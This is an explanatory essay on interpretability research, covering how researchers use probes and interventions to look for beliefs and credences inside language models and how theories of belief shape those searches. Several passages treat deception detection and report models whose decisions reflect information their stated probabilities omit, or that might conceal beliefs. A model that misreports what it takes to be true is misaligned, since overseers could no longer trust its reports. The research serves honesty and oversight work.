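# What Counts as a Belief in a Language Model, and Why Interpretability Has No Agreed Standard

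## Language models, probes and the search for beliefs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Interpretability researchers try to explain what the models do in terms a person can understand, and much of their work concerns the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Some hope to use those numbers to work out what a model believes, such as whether it takes a statement it has just produced to be true. A reliable way to do this would help to catch deception, because deceiving someone means misleading them knowingly, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) note in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. But researchers disagree about what counts as a belief, which affects both what they find and how far anyone can trust their findings.

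### How a transformer turns text into predictions

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Suppose a user types "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network reworks each token's list separately. The list that a layer produces for one token is called an activation, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers.

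Information travels only forwards through the text. In "The earth is round", the activations at "The" contain nothing about the earth or its shape, while those at "round" can draw on the whole sentence. Researchers who want to know how a model has processed a statement therefore usually look at the activations at the end of it.

After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Paris" should get a high probability and "banana" a tiny one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

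Activations differ for every prompt, but the weights stay the same. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the network turns input into output. In the first phase of training, the model predicts the next token of an existing passage, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the real next token more probable. Later phases adjust the weights to favour answers that people rate highly.

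Neither phase directly trains a model to hold true beliefs, and some critics conclude that a system trained to predict sequences cannot really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track what is true because that helps it predict text. Experiments are needed to determine whether any model does so.

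### Propositions, beliefs and credences

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Belief* (2006, revised 2023). Believing something requires neither reflection nor doubt. Most adults, for example, believe that they have heads. A person believes a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition.

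Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system does not show whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition does not show the system's attitude toward it. A system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal, and a system can also merely suppose a proposition for the sake of an argument or a story.

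Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. On the standard account, a person's credence is reflected in the bets they should accept. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if it is open and nothing if it is closed.

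Philosophers distinguish active ("occurrent") judgments from standing ("dispositional") beliefs. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, she may be thinking this, which makes it an active judgment. When she is thinking about something else, she still holds it as a standing belief. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks, where standing beliefs would be in the weights and active judgments in the activations. A researcher who examines activations while a model processes "Paris is the capital of France" is therefore looking for an active judgment, and can only infer the standing belief behind it.

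### Why researchers look inside

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives two reasons not to rely on what a model says it believes. The first is that models confidently state falsehoods. The second is that a model can answer a question about its beliefs without using any internal record of them, because its training only requires a reasonable reply.

Better training does not easily remove the problem. Developers usually cannot read a system's beliefs, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a training objective that depends only on behaviour therefore cannot directly reward a system for saying what it believes. Rewarding true answers sometimes encourages honesty indirectly, because a system that seeks the reward does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be true. But if the people marking the answers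 make mistakes, they may reward dishonesty.

With people there is a way round unreliable statements, which is money. Offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows, and the choice shows which they think more likely. To get an exact credence, pay them for a forecast. Under the Brier score, a common payment rule, a person who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. If the person's real credence is p, the expected payment is

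1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

and this is largest when x equals p. Someone with a credence of 0.75 expects about 81 cents from announcing 0.75, but only 75 cents from announcing either 0.5 or 1. Honesty pays best.

That argument requires a forecaster who wants money. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a model cannot receive money, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it had a bank account. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) agree in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is hard to justify assuming that a model has any particular preferences, and hard to offer it a credible incentive.

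Pretend bets turn out to be informative. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) reports a pilot experiment with fictional coins in which answers with the largest stakes were right about 99% of the time and answers with small stakes were much less reliable, although betting barely improved accuracy overall. Smolin and Wilder asked each of nine models 16 questions about every case in three sets of 500: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Some questions asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. For the strongest models, a single number inferred for each case predicted the remaining answers well. Smolin and Wilder interpret this number as a degree of belief. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the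 choice was presented as a bet.

So behaviour is better evidence than it seemed in 2023, when Levinstein and Herrmann could object that a model only produces text. But a pretend bet does not penalise a model for concealing its beliefs, whereas a person who bets against their own beliefs loses money. Yamin and colleagues also found that, in medical diagnosis tasks, models' decisions reflected information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

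Models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). When an experimenter changes the prompt and gets a different answer, the new prompt may have changed the model's belief or may only have led it to play a role.

Despite these difficulties, researchers have one great advantage when they study a model instead of a human subject. They can see every weight and activation, change any of them, and start again from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a brain.

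### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to detect some property from them. To look for beliefs, they run true and false statements through the model, record an activation for each (typically near the end of the statement, in a late layer) and train the probe to classify the statements as true or false using only these activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

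An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and four statements produced these:

| Statement | Activation | First number minus second | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Cairo is in Egypt (true) | (6, 4) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Egypt (false) | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Cairo is in France (false) | (4, 6) | −2 | 0.12 |

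The difference between the two numbers separates true statements from false ones, although neither number does so alone, and training could lead a probe to find it. The probe converts this difference s, the first number minus the second, into an output between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a new statement, "Lima is in Peru", produces the activation (5, 2), then s is 3 and the output is 0.95. On a graph, the true statements lie towards the lower right and the false ones towards the upper left. The direction from false to true is a truth direction.

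The probe's figure of 0.95 is based on a pattern that correlates with truth in the training statements. That correlation alone doesn't show that 0.95 is the model's credence that Lima is in Peru. Chalmers, setting out the standard objection, points out that correlations are easy to find. The pattern might reflect something other than truth, or it might be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use.

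An intervention tests for that last possibility. The researcher changes an activation or a weight and checks how the output changes. In the invented example, the researcher could add (2, −2) to the activation for "Paris is in Egypt", moving it from (1, 3) to (3, 1), and then have the model answer whether the statement was true. If the answer switches from no to yes, the later layers were responding to what changed. If the answer stays the same, the model may be getting the relevant information from somewhere else.

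Lincroft and colleagues copy an activation from one prompt into another. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". When they run the Colosseum prompt again and replace one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run, the model answers "Paris".

Interventions on a model's weights are meant to change its standing beliefs. Chalmers describes a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of a middle layer of the language model GPT-J to associate the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The edited model advised flying to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which would be odd if the edit had replaced one belief with another.

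Recent results can be just as hard to interpret. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight open models yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds where, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a probe recovered the prompt-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, so anyone who read only those answers would have missed the information that the probe recovered.

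Ding and Zhang then intervened on one of the models. Erasing a direction associated with the right answer removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for paired prompts with opposite answers. Pushing activations along the same direction barely changed the model's output. Copying in a whole activation from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of the model's wrong answers. The model evidently makes some use of this information, but it looks more like a supposition, or a grasp of what the prompt implies, than a belief, since it would be strange to say the model believes that smoking prevents cancer.

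### The Eiffel Tower example

The disagreement about what counts as a belief appears even in simple cases. For example, one can ask which of three things, if any, believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris: the tower itself, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and an agent (a language model that can operate a computer) that books travel and a hotel in Paris when someone asks for a trip to the tower.

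Three people who worked through these cases together agreed that the tower has no beliefs, even though its location makes the proposition true. They also agreed that the agent believes the tower is in Paris. They disagreed about the model that completes the sentence. One said it has no belief because it cannot act on the information. Another thought that completing the sentence correctly was enough for some kind of belief.

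Inability to act does not alone show that a model lacks beliefs, because a person with total paralysis cannot act on their beliefs either and still has them. Perhaps belief depends on what the model would do if it could act. But then one correct completion is weak evidence, and it would be better to see the model rely on the tower's location when reasoning about something else. Those who attribute the belief to the model can reply that the completion is a good predictor of what happens when someone turns the model into an agent and asks it to arrange a trip. The agent may even have exactly the same weights. If so, anyone who grants a belief to the agent but denies it to the model has to explain how connecting the model to a booking site created one.

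The two sides can agree on everything the model does and still disagree about which of those things amounts to believing. Different theories of belief support different answers, so more facts about the model may not settle the dispute. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein called the field "pre-paradigmatic", with separate groups engineering solutions to particular problems without a shared understanding of the goal. Two years later Smolin and Wilder still reported significant debate over whether attributing beliefs to language models is legitimate, and they left open whether a belief requires any particular kind of internal state.

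Researchers looking for beliefs in language models do not agree on what property an internal state must have to count as a belief.

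## What theories of belief tell a researcher to look for

The main philosophical theories of belief usually agree on what ordinary adults believe, because an adult who believes that Paris is in France remembers it, says so and acts on it. A language model might do some of these things without the others. A researcher searching a model for that belief would therefore look in different places depending on the theory, and would have different reasons for concluding that it was absent.

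### A state that means "Paris is in France"

Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept at least the core of representationalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, someone believes that Paris is in France if they have an internal representation with that content and can draw on it when they reason or plan a trip.

Jerry Fodor held that these representations are sentences in a "language of thought". Such sentences have reusable parts, which would explain why people who can think that Paris is in France can also think that France is in Paris. A researcher who follows Fodor would look for a component for Paris, another for France, and something that binds them in the right order. Chalmers describes a 2024 experiment by Feng and colleagues with roughly this design. One probe picked out names from a model's activations, another picked out countries, and a third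 matched names to countries. Together they could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The search would fail if a network had no such components, or if it had them but never used the combination in reasoning.

A person can believe something without storing a sentence for it, though. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France also believes that it is not in Peru, Chad or Japan, and presumably nobody stores a sentence for each. Representationalists usually call these beliefs implicit, because the person can quickly derive them from something stored. A harder case is a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although nothing in its code represents that strategy. A representationalist who counts this pattern as a belief has nearly given up requiring that beliefs be represented.

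Fred Dretske's version starts from function. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is toxic to them. The magnets have the function of indicating where the safe water is. Dretske thought that a creature has beliefs if it has many such indicators that work together, are acquired partly through learning and are ready to guide behaviour, a standard the bacteria don't meet.

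In a network, training would take the place of evolution, and a researcher would look for a state that training shaped because the state tracked something. A state that tracks whether the sentence the model is reading is true, whatever the sentence is about, is a better candidate than one that tracks whether Paris is in France. "Paris is in France" was true throughout training, so no state could vary with whether it was true.

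Ruth Millikan also ties content to history. On her view, two states with the same causes and effects today can have different functions because they developed differently. Weights and activations alone would then not be enough to show what a state represents. If a state separated true sentences from false ones only by accident, it would not represent truth, even if a probe could read it accurately.

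### What the state does

Functionalists define a belief by its typical causes and effects. A hard drive can be plastic or steel, provided it does a hard drive's job, and the same goes for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists four causal roles that philosophers often consider characteristic of belief. Applied to Paris, they look like this:

- **Inference:** someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France, and that capitals lie inside their countries, comes to believe that Paris is in France.
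- **Perception:** someone who looks carefully at a map of France comes to believe that the map shows Paris inside the border.
- **Action:** someone who wants to visit France, and believes that going to Paris would achieve this, forms an intention to go, unless they want something else more.
- **Assertion:** someone who believes that Paris is in France says so when conditions favour sincerity.

A researcher could test a candidate state by changing it so that the model places Paris in Italy. The model's answers about which language Parisians speak and which government they vote for should then change too. If only the completion of "Paris is in" changes, the state does not play the role of a belief. The Eiffel Tower edit described earlier gave mixed results on this kind of test, since it changed the model's travel advice but not its answer about which tower Rome has.

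Philosophers also disagree about which roles matter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism can't settle whether AI systems have beliefs until someone specifies the role. The paper considers language agents, programs that use a language model and keep information such as plans in ordinary written language. If the role comes from common sense, these agents can plausibly have beliefs, because their designers made the written records work roughly the way people ordinarily think beliefs work. If the role has to come from the scientific psychology of humans, the agents may not qualify, because their internal workings are so different from those of humans. The paper adds that language agents have a language of thought, which is English. A researcher who agreed could look for "Paris is in France" in an agent's notes before examining any activations.

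### Patterns in behaviour

Dispositionalists define a belief by its effects alone. On this view, believing that Paris is in France means being disposed, for example, to agree when someone says so, to be surprised by evidence against it, and to rely on it when making plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a football fan. Even if nobody knows what is inside his head, it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

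One objection is that behaviour depends on other attitudes too. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. People also hide their beliefs, as a Muscovite who disapproved of Stalin's purges in 1937 would have. Eric Schwitzgebel and other "liberal" dispositionalists respond by counting private dispositions, such as feeling surprise or saying something silently to oneself. They also allow dispositions to be described in terms of other beliefs and desires.

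A dispositionalist would test a model with many prompts. They might ask it where Paris is, give it a passage that puts Paris in Germany to see whether it corrects the mistake, and have it plan a rail tour of France. There may be no clear line between finding the belief and not finding it. Schwitzgebel uses the term "in-between believing" for people who fit the pattern only partly, and Chalmers suggests treating models whose answers change with the prompt in a similar way. Probes might still help a dispositionalist predict what a model would do in untested situations, including ones where it has a reason to conceal something.

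Interpretivists also begin with behaviour, but they define belief by what an outside observer could successfully attribute. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do: apply physics, assume that it will work as designed, or attribute beliefs and desires to it and assume that it will act rationally. He called the third the intentional stance. On his account, a model believes that Paris is in France if attributing this belief reveals a pattern in its behaviour that the other methods miss. The attribution fails if it does not help predict the model's behaviour, or if a simpler description, such as a table of memorised completions, predicts it just as well.

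Smolin and Wilder similarly judge models by whether attributing beliefs to them predicts their outputs. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Dennett would say that accepting the results already means accepting that the models have beliefs.

In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language has to work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together, because the evidence cannot include detailed knowledge of what the speaker believes. If the speaker rejects the sentence "Paris is in France", they may be wrong about Paris, or they may use "France" to mean somewhere else.

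### Credences from choices

Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage showed how to recover a person's credences from their preferences. According to *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023), philosophers usually take Ramsey's and Savage's theorems to show that if someone's preferences obey certain rules, exactly one set of credences and one set of utilities make that person always prefer the option with the highest expected utility. Utilities are numbers for how much the person wants each outcome, and only their zero point and unit are arbitrary.

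A simple case shows how this works. Offer someone a choice between two tickets for the same prize. Ticket A wins if Paris is in France, and ticket B wins with a known probability q. Let p be the person's credence that Paris is in France, u the utility of the prize and v the utility of getting nothing. The expected utilities are

A: pu + (1 − p)v

B: qu + (1 − q)v

and A's advantage over B is (p − q)(u − v). Anyone who wants the prize has u greater than v, so they should choose A when p is greater than q and B when it is smaller. The experimenter changes q until the person no longer minds which ticket they get. If that happens at 0.98, their credence is 0.98. The experimenter does not need to know how much the person wants the prize, as long as they want it equally whether or not Paris is in France.

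A researcher applying this method to a model would need only a consistent set of choices, with no data from inside the network. They would fail to find credences if no combination of credences and utilities fitted those choices. For instance, no utilities can explain a system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The method also can't be applied if models have no preferences, a possibility that Herrmann and Levinstein left open.

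Even a precise credence may not settle whether someone has a belief. Someone with a ticket in a huge fair lottery might have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose, but some philosophers think a rational person would treat the matter as open and not believe that the ticket will lose. The same person may believe that their son is at school with a credence well below 0.9999. If these philosophers are right, a credence of 0.98 that Paris is in France does not by itself amount to believing it.

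### Solving for Karl, and for a network

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, drew on both Davidson and decision theory. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, but nothing about his mind or language. The problem is to "solve for the rest", which means Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis proposed six principles to constrain the answer. Suppose that Karl speaks French:

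| Principle | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes roughly what we would believe if we had his evidence | He has seen ordinary maps, so he believes that Paris is in France |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | He wants to be in France, so he boards a train to Paris |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say only true things, and he and his listeners expect this of each other | He avoids saying "Paris est en France" unless Paris is in France |
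| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences | The rule for "est en" also covers "Rome est en Italie" |
| Manifestation | What he could be brought to say normally shows what he believes | With no reason to lie, he will say "Paris est en France" |
| Triangle | His beliefs are the same whether we state them in his language or ours | He is as confident of "Paris est en France" as he is that Paris is in France |

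Lewis preferred to work out a person's beliefs and desires first, from all their behaviour and the evidence available to them, and then work out what their sentences mean. He thought a method based on Davidson's work relied too much on language. Lewis's order is difficult to follow for a chatbot that does little except produce text, although an agent that books trains gives an interpreter more behaviour to consider.

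Two interpretations of Karl's beliefs might fit the evidence equally well. Dennett and Davidson accepted that in some such cases there is no fact about which is right. Lewis accepted that the principles might conflict and leave several reasonable compromises. But if two interpretations satisfied every principle perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. Interpretability researchers face the same choice when two probes fit all their data but classify a new sentence differently. They can accept that the model has no definite belief about it, or look for a further requirement for choosing between the probes.

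Elliott argues that Lewis, whom philosophers often class as an interpretivist, was a functionalist who took beliefs to be real inner states with a particular causal role and used the interpreter only to dramatise the problem. Lewis often treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit, because he thought common sense gave no good guidance on how to divide it into parts. He also compared the contents of beliefs to the numbers on a temperature scale. We can use the number 20 to describe how warm some water is without expecting to find a 20 in the water. Similarly, "Paris is in France" might correctly describe part of what a network's overall state does, even if no particular part of the network stands for it. A search for one local state could then miss a belief that the network has.

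Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, since nobody could have all the physical facts. Chalmers proposes a version for computational systems that is closer to a real-life task, because researchers with full access to a model can know nearly all the computational facts. The task is to work out a network's propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment.

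Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability. Its central challenge is "thought logging", which means building a system that records an AI system's attitudes over time. For an agent that arranges travel, a log might contain the goal that a customer reaches France, a judgment with credence 0.98 that Paris is in France, and the action of booking a ticket to Paris. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless similar propositions. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments or the most important attitudes, or letting users search for particular ones. He wrote in 2025 that no broad and reliable technique for thought logging existed yet.

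### Information and use

To build a thought log, a researcher needs a way to work out what a given activation represents. Chalmers identifies two principles that many philosophical theories rely on. Under the information principle, a state represents what it carries information about, so its content depends on what causes it. Under the use principle, a state's content depends on its effects on later processing and behaviour. Dretske relies mainly on information, while Davidson and Dennett rely on use.

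Changing a network's activations can show whether it uses the information that a probe finds in them. Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods in a 2023 study of a network trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes detected from the network's activations whether, for example, a black tile was on the square e4. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe detected a white tile there instead, and the network began making moves that fit a board with a white tile on e4. Chalmers thinks this is stronger evidence than the probe results alone that the network represents the board.

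Explaining representation in terms of information seems to work well for perception. If a neuron fires when there is an edge at a certain angle, it plausibly represents edges at that angle. But this approach works less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy.

The use principle works better for abstract concepts, but it often leaves several possible answers, because behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together. Someone might make the same trip to Paris because they want to visit France and believe that Paris is there, or because they want to visit Germany and wrongly believe that Paris is in Germany. Watching what the traveller does on arrival would help, but one could adjust the supposed beliefs and desires again to fit. Philosophers therefore widely believe that neither principle can give a complete theory alone, and more and more theories use both. Jacqueline Harding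 adds the condition that a state must be able to misrepresent.

### An argument that some networks have no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that a certain kind of network contains nothing that could be a belief. The argument has four premises:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each of which has a meaning and can have effects while others stay idle.
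2. Some networks store all their information in the same weights, so that no part holds any single proposition.
3. Such networks therefore contain no separate, meaningful states of the kind that common sense requires.
4. If a better theory replaces an old one and contains nothing like the old theory's entities, those entities do not exist.

They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs. They took no position on whether it does.

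To support the claim about common sense, they described Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. They also described Inspector Clouseau, who knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and returned on the morning train, but also knows that the hotel is closed and the train no longer runs. If Clouseau infers that the butler is lying, then according to common sense there is an answer to whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

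To illustrate the kind of network they had in mind, they trained one with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to classify 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no single difference was the belief that fish have eggs.

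Applying the premise about replaced theories requires judgment about whether the things a theory described exist. Scientists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, and now think that no such fluid exists. Earlier astronomers were wrong about how the planets move, but nobody concluded from this that the planets do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that no general rule separates these cases.

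A language model is a network, so researchers can investigate directly how it stores "Paris is in France" without settling how human memory works.

Critics replied that the networks might store propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that this discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to the critics to show that it was likely. Some relevant evidence has since come from a 2024 study, described by Chalmers, in which Templeton and colleagues translated activations from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into a list of 34 million numbers, only about 100 of which were active at a time. One number responded especially to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing it made the model keep bringing up the bridge. So a network can contain meaningful states that are active at some times and idle at others. But a concept of a bridge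 is not a belief about one, and Chalmers thinks it is out of the question that every proposition has its own number.

Another reply identifies beliefs with patterns of activation. "Dogs have fur" produced the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) in the first network's hidden units, so perhaps that pattern was the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, since many people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, while an activation pattern disappears as soon as the network processes another input. This is a good objection to treating activations as standing beliefs, but it leaves open whether they can be active judgments.

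A standing belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but argued that they are not separate from one another, so it would make no sense to say that Clouseau's information about the train caused his conclusion while his information about the hotel did nothing. In a transformer, this distinction sometimes does make sense. If a prompt mentions both the hotel and the train, a researcher can change activations at the words about the train and see whether the model still concludes that the butler is lying. Facts stored only in the weights are harder to separate.

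Finally, one can deny that beliefs have to be separate states. Chalmers thinks that a network can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, and dispositionalists would say that Rudolfo has beliefs however his memory works. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory and conclude only that we had been wrong about what beliefs are like. Ramsey and colleagues objected that this reasoning would save almost any discarded concept, since one could equally say that phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, exists and is oxygen. The objection is fair against giving up most of the theory, but weaker against someone who keeps the role of beliefs in reasoning and action and gives up only the idea that each belief is stored separately.

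### The next-word objection

Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two influential versions of the objection that a system trained to predict text cannot have beliefs. In 2021, Bender and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, with no reference to meaning and no model of the world. In 2022, Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. He accepted that a model "stores" knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does, where it is a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia "knew" Burundi was south of Rwanda.

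Levinstein and Herrmann answer with the distinction between goals and means mentioned earlier. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to make any. Similarly, keeping track of where Paris is could help a model predict the next word in guidebooks, news reports and train timetables.

Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that this must happen. Philosophers and biologists have modelled situations in which creatures do better by misperceiving what they stand to gain, and others in which learning from the environment brings no net benefit. The text that models learn from also includes novels, lies and mistakes, and predicting a false sentence requires information about what its author would write. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

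Their reply defeats the argument that training on prediction rules out belief. It also suggests a way to test the encyclopedia comparison. Wikipedia contains the sentence "Paris is in France", but it doesn't use that sentence to work out anything else. A model that uses the information to answer new questions differs from an encyclopedia in a way that matters under most theories of belief.

Another worry is that a model trained on text might have attitudes only about words and none about the city of Paris. Chalmers finds this tricky, but thinks models can at least represent the structure of the world outside language, and that their words arguably inherit meanings from the people who wrote the training text.

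### Is the disagreement only about a word?

Chalmers proposes avoiding some of these disputes by studying "generalised propositional attitudes". People usually think of beliefs as mental states, so anyone who doubts that an AI system has a mind will doubt that it has beliefs. Generalised propositional attitudes do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. Schwitzgebel has similarly proposed a concept, "belief*", that leaves aside questions about consciousness.

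Chalmers also thinks it is worth asking whether AI systems have genuine beliefs. But he says the word covers several notions, which he labels belief1, belief2 and so on, and that arguments about which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. If belief1 requires only a state that tracks the truth and affects what a model says, and belief2 also requires the ability to act on that state in pursuit of a goal, then a model that completes "Paris is in" with "France" might have belief1 without belief2. Two people who disagree about whether the model has a belief could both be right, because they could be using different notions. Much of the disagreement about the Eiffel Tower example looks verbal in this way.

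Even if everyone adopted these labels, some disagreements would remain, such as whether a particular model has a state that both tracks the truth and affects its answers. That question is about the model rather than the labels, and Chalmers accepts that there can be real disputes about which systems have which kinds of attitude.

Researchers also have to decide which notion of belief suits their purpose before they train a probe, because the choice determines which examples they should train it on and what would count as success. Someone building a lie detector needs a notion that separates what a model takes to be true from what it says. Having a generalised attitude doesn't require that separation, since a thermostat has one to the temperature but cannot lie about it. Dennett's account may be enough for someone who only wants to predict which train an agent will book.

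## How the choice of target decides what a search finds

The effect of the choice of target is easiest to see when researchers already know the right answer. The best example is a network trained on the board game Othello.

### Two ways to read an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so working out the current position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

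*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), the Othello study that Chalmers discusses, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games to predict the next legal move. The transformer never received a board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

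Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. They began with linear probes, which multiply each number in the activation by a fixed amount and add up the results. The best of these misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which has an extra layer and can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, misclassified only 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

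In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes why this looked wrong. Some neurons (single numbers computed inside a layer) became active on every other move. One of them responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases D1 holds one of the opponent's discs and E2 holds one of the current player's.

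Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes on the same network with the labels mine, yours and empty instead of black, white and empty. "Mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, the error fell almost to zero.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
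|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

Some arithmetic shows why linear probes did poorly on the first set of labels. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 when a square holds a disc belonging to the player about to move, and −1 when it holds an opponent's disc. Then +1 means black on black's turn and white on white's turn. Over a whole game the number is almost unrelated to colour, and a linear probe can't fix this by multiplying it by a fixed weight. The probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. If it recognised all of these and guessed the colour of the rest, it would be right about 53% + 23.5% = 76.5% of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved.

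To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply the number by a second number that is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A nonlinear probe can learn to do this, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probe did. If so, the probe did part of the calculation they attributed to the network.

Only one set of labels matched the way the network stored the board, but interventions worked with both and so did not expose the mismatch. When Li and colleagues changed the activations to alter one disc, the network's predictions had an average of 0.12 errors compared with the legal moves on the altered board, down from 2.68 without the change. Nanda and colleagues reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10 just by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction.

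Nanda and colleagues say their findings do not contradict the earlier black-and-white result, and colour does follow from "mine or yours" together with whose turn it is. But a team that used only linear probes and colour labels could easily have concluded that the network did not represent the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white are what a human spectator sees. They also admit that it isn't always clear which description is the natural one. For example, if a network that calculates gravity stores the square of the distance between two objects, one could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared.

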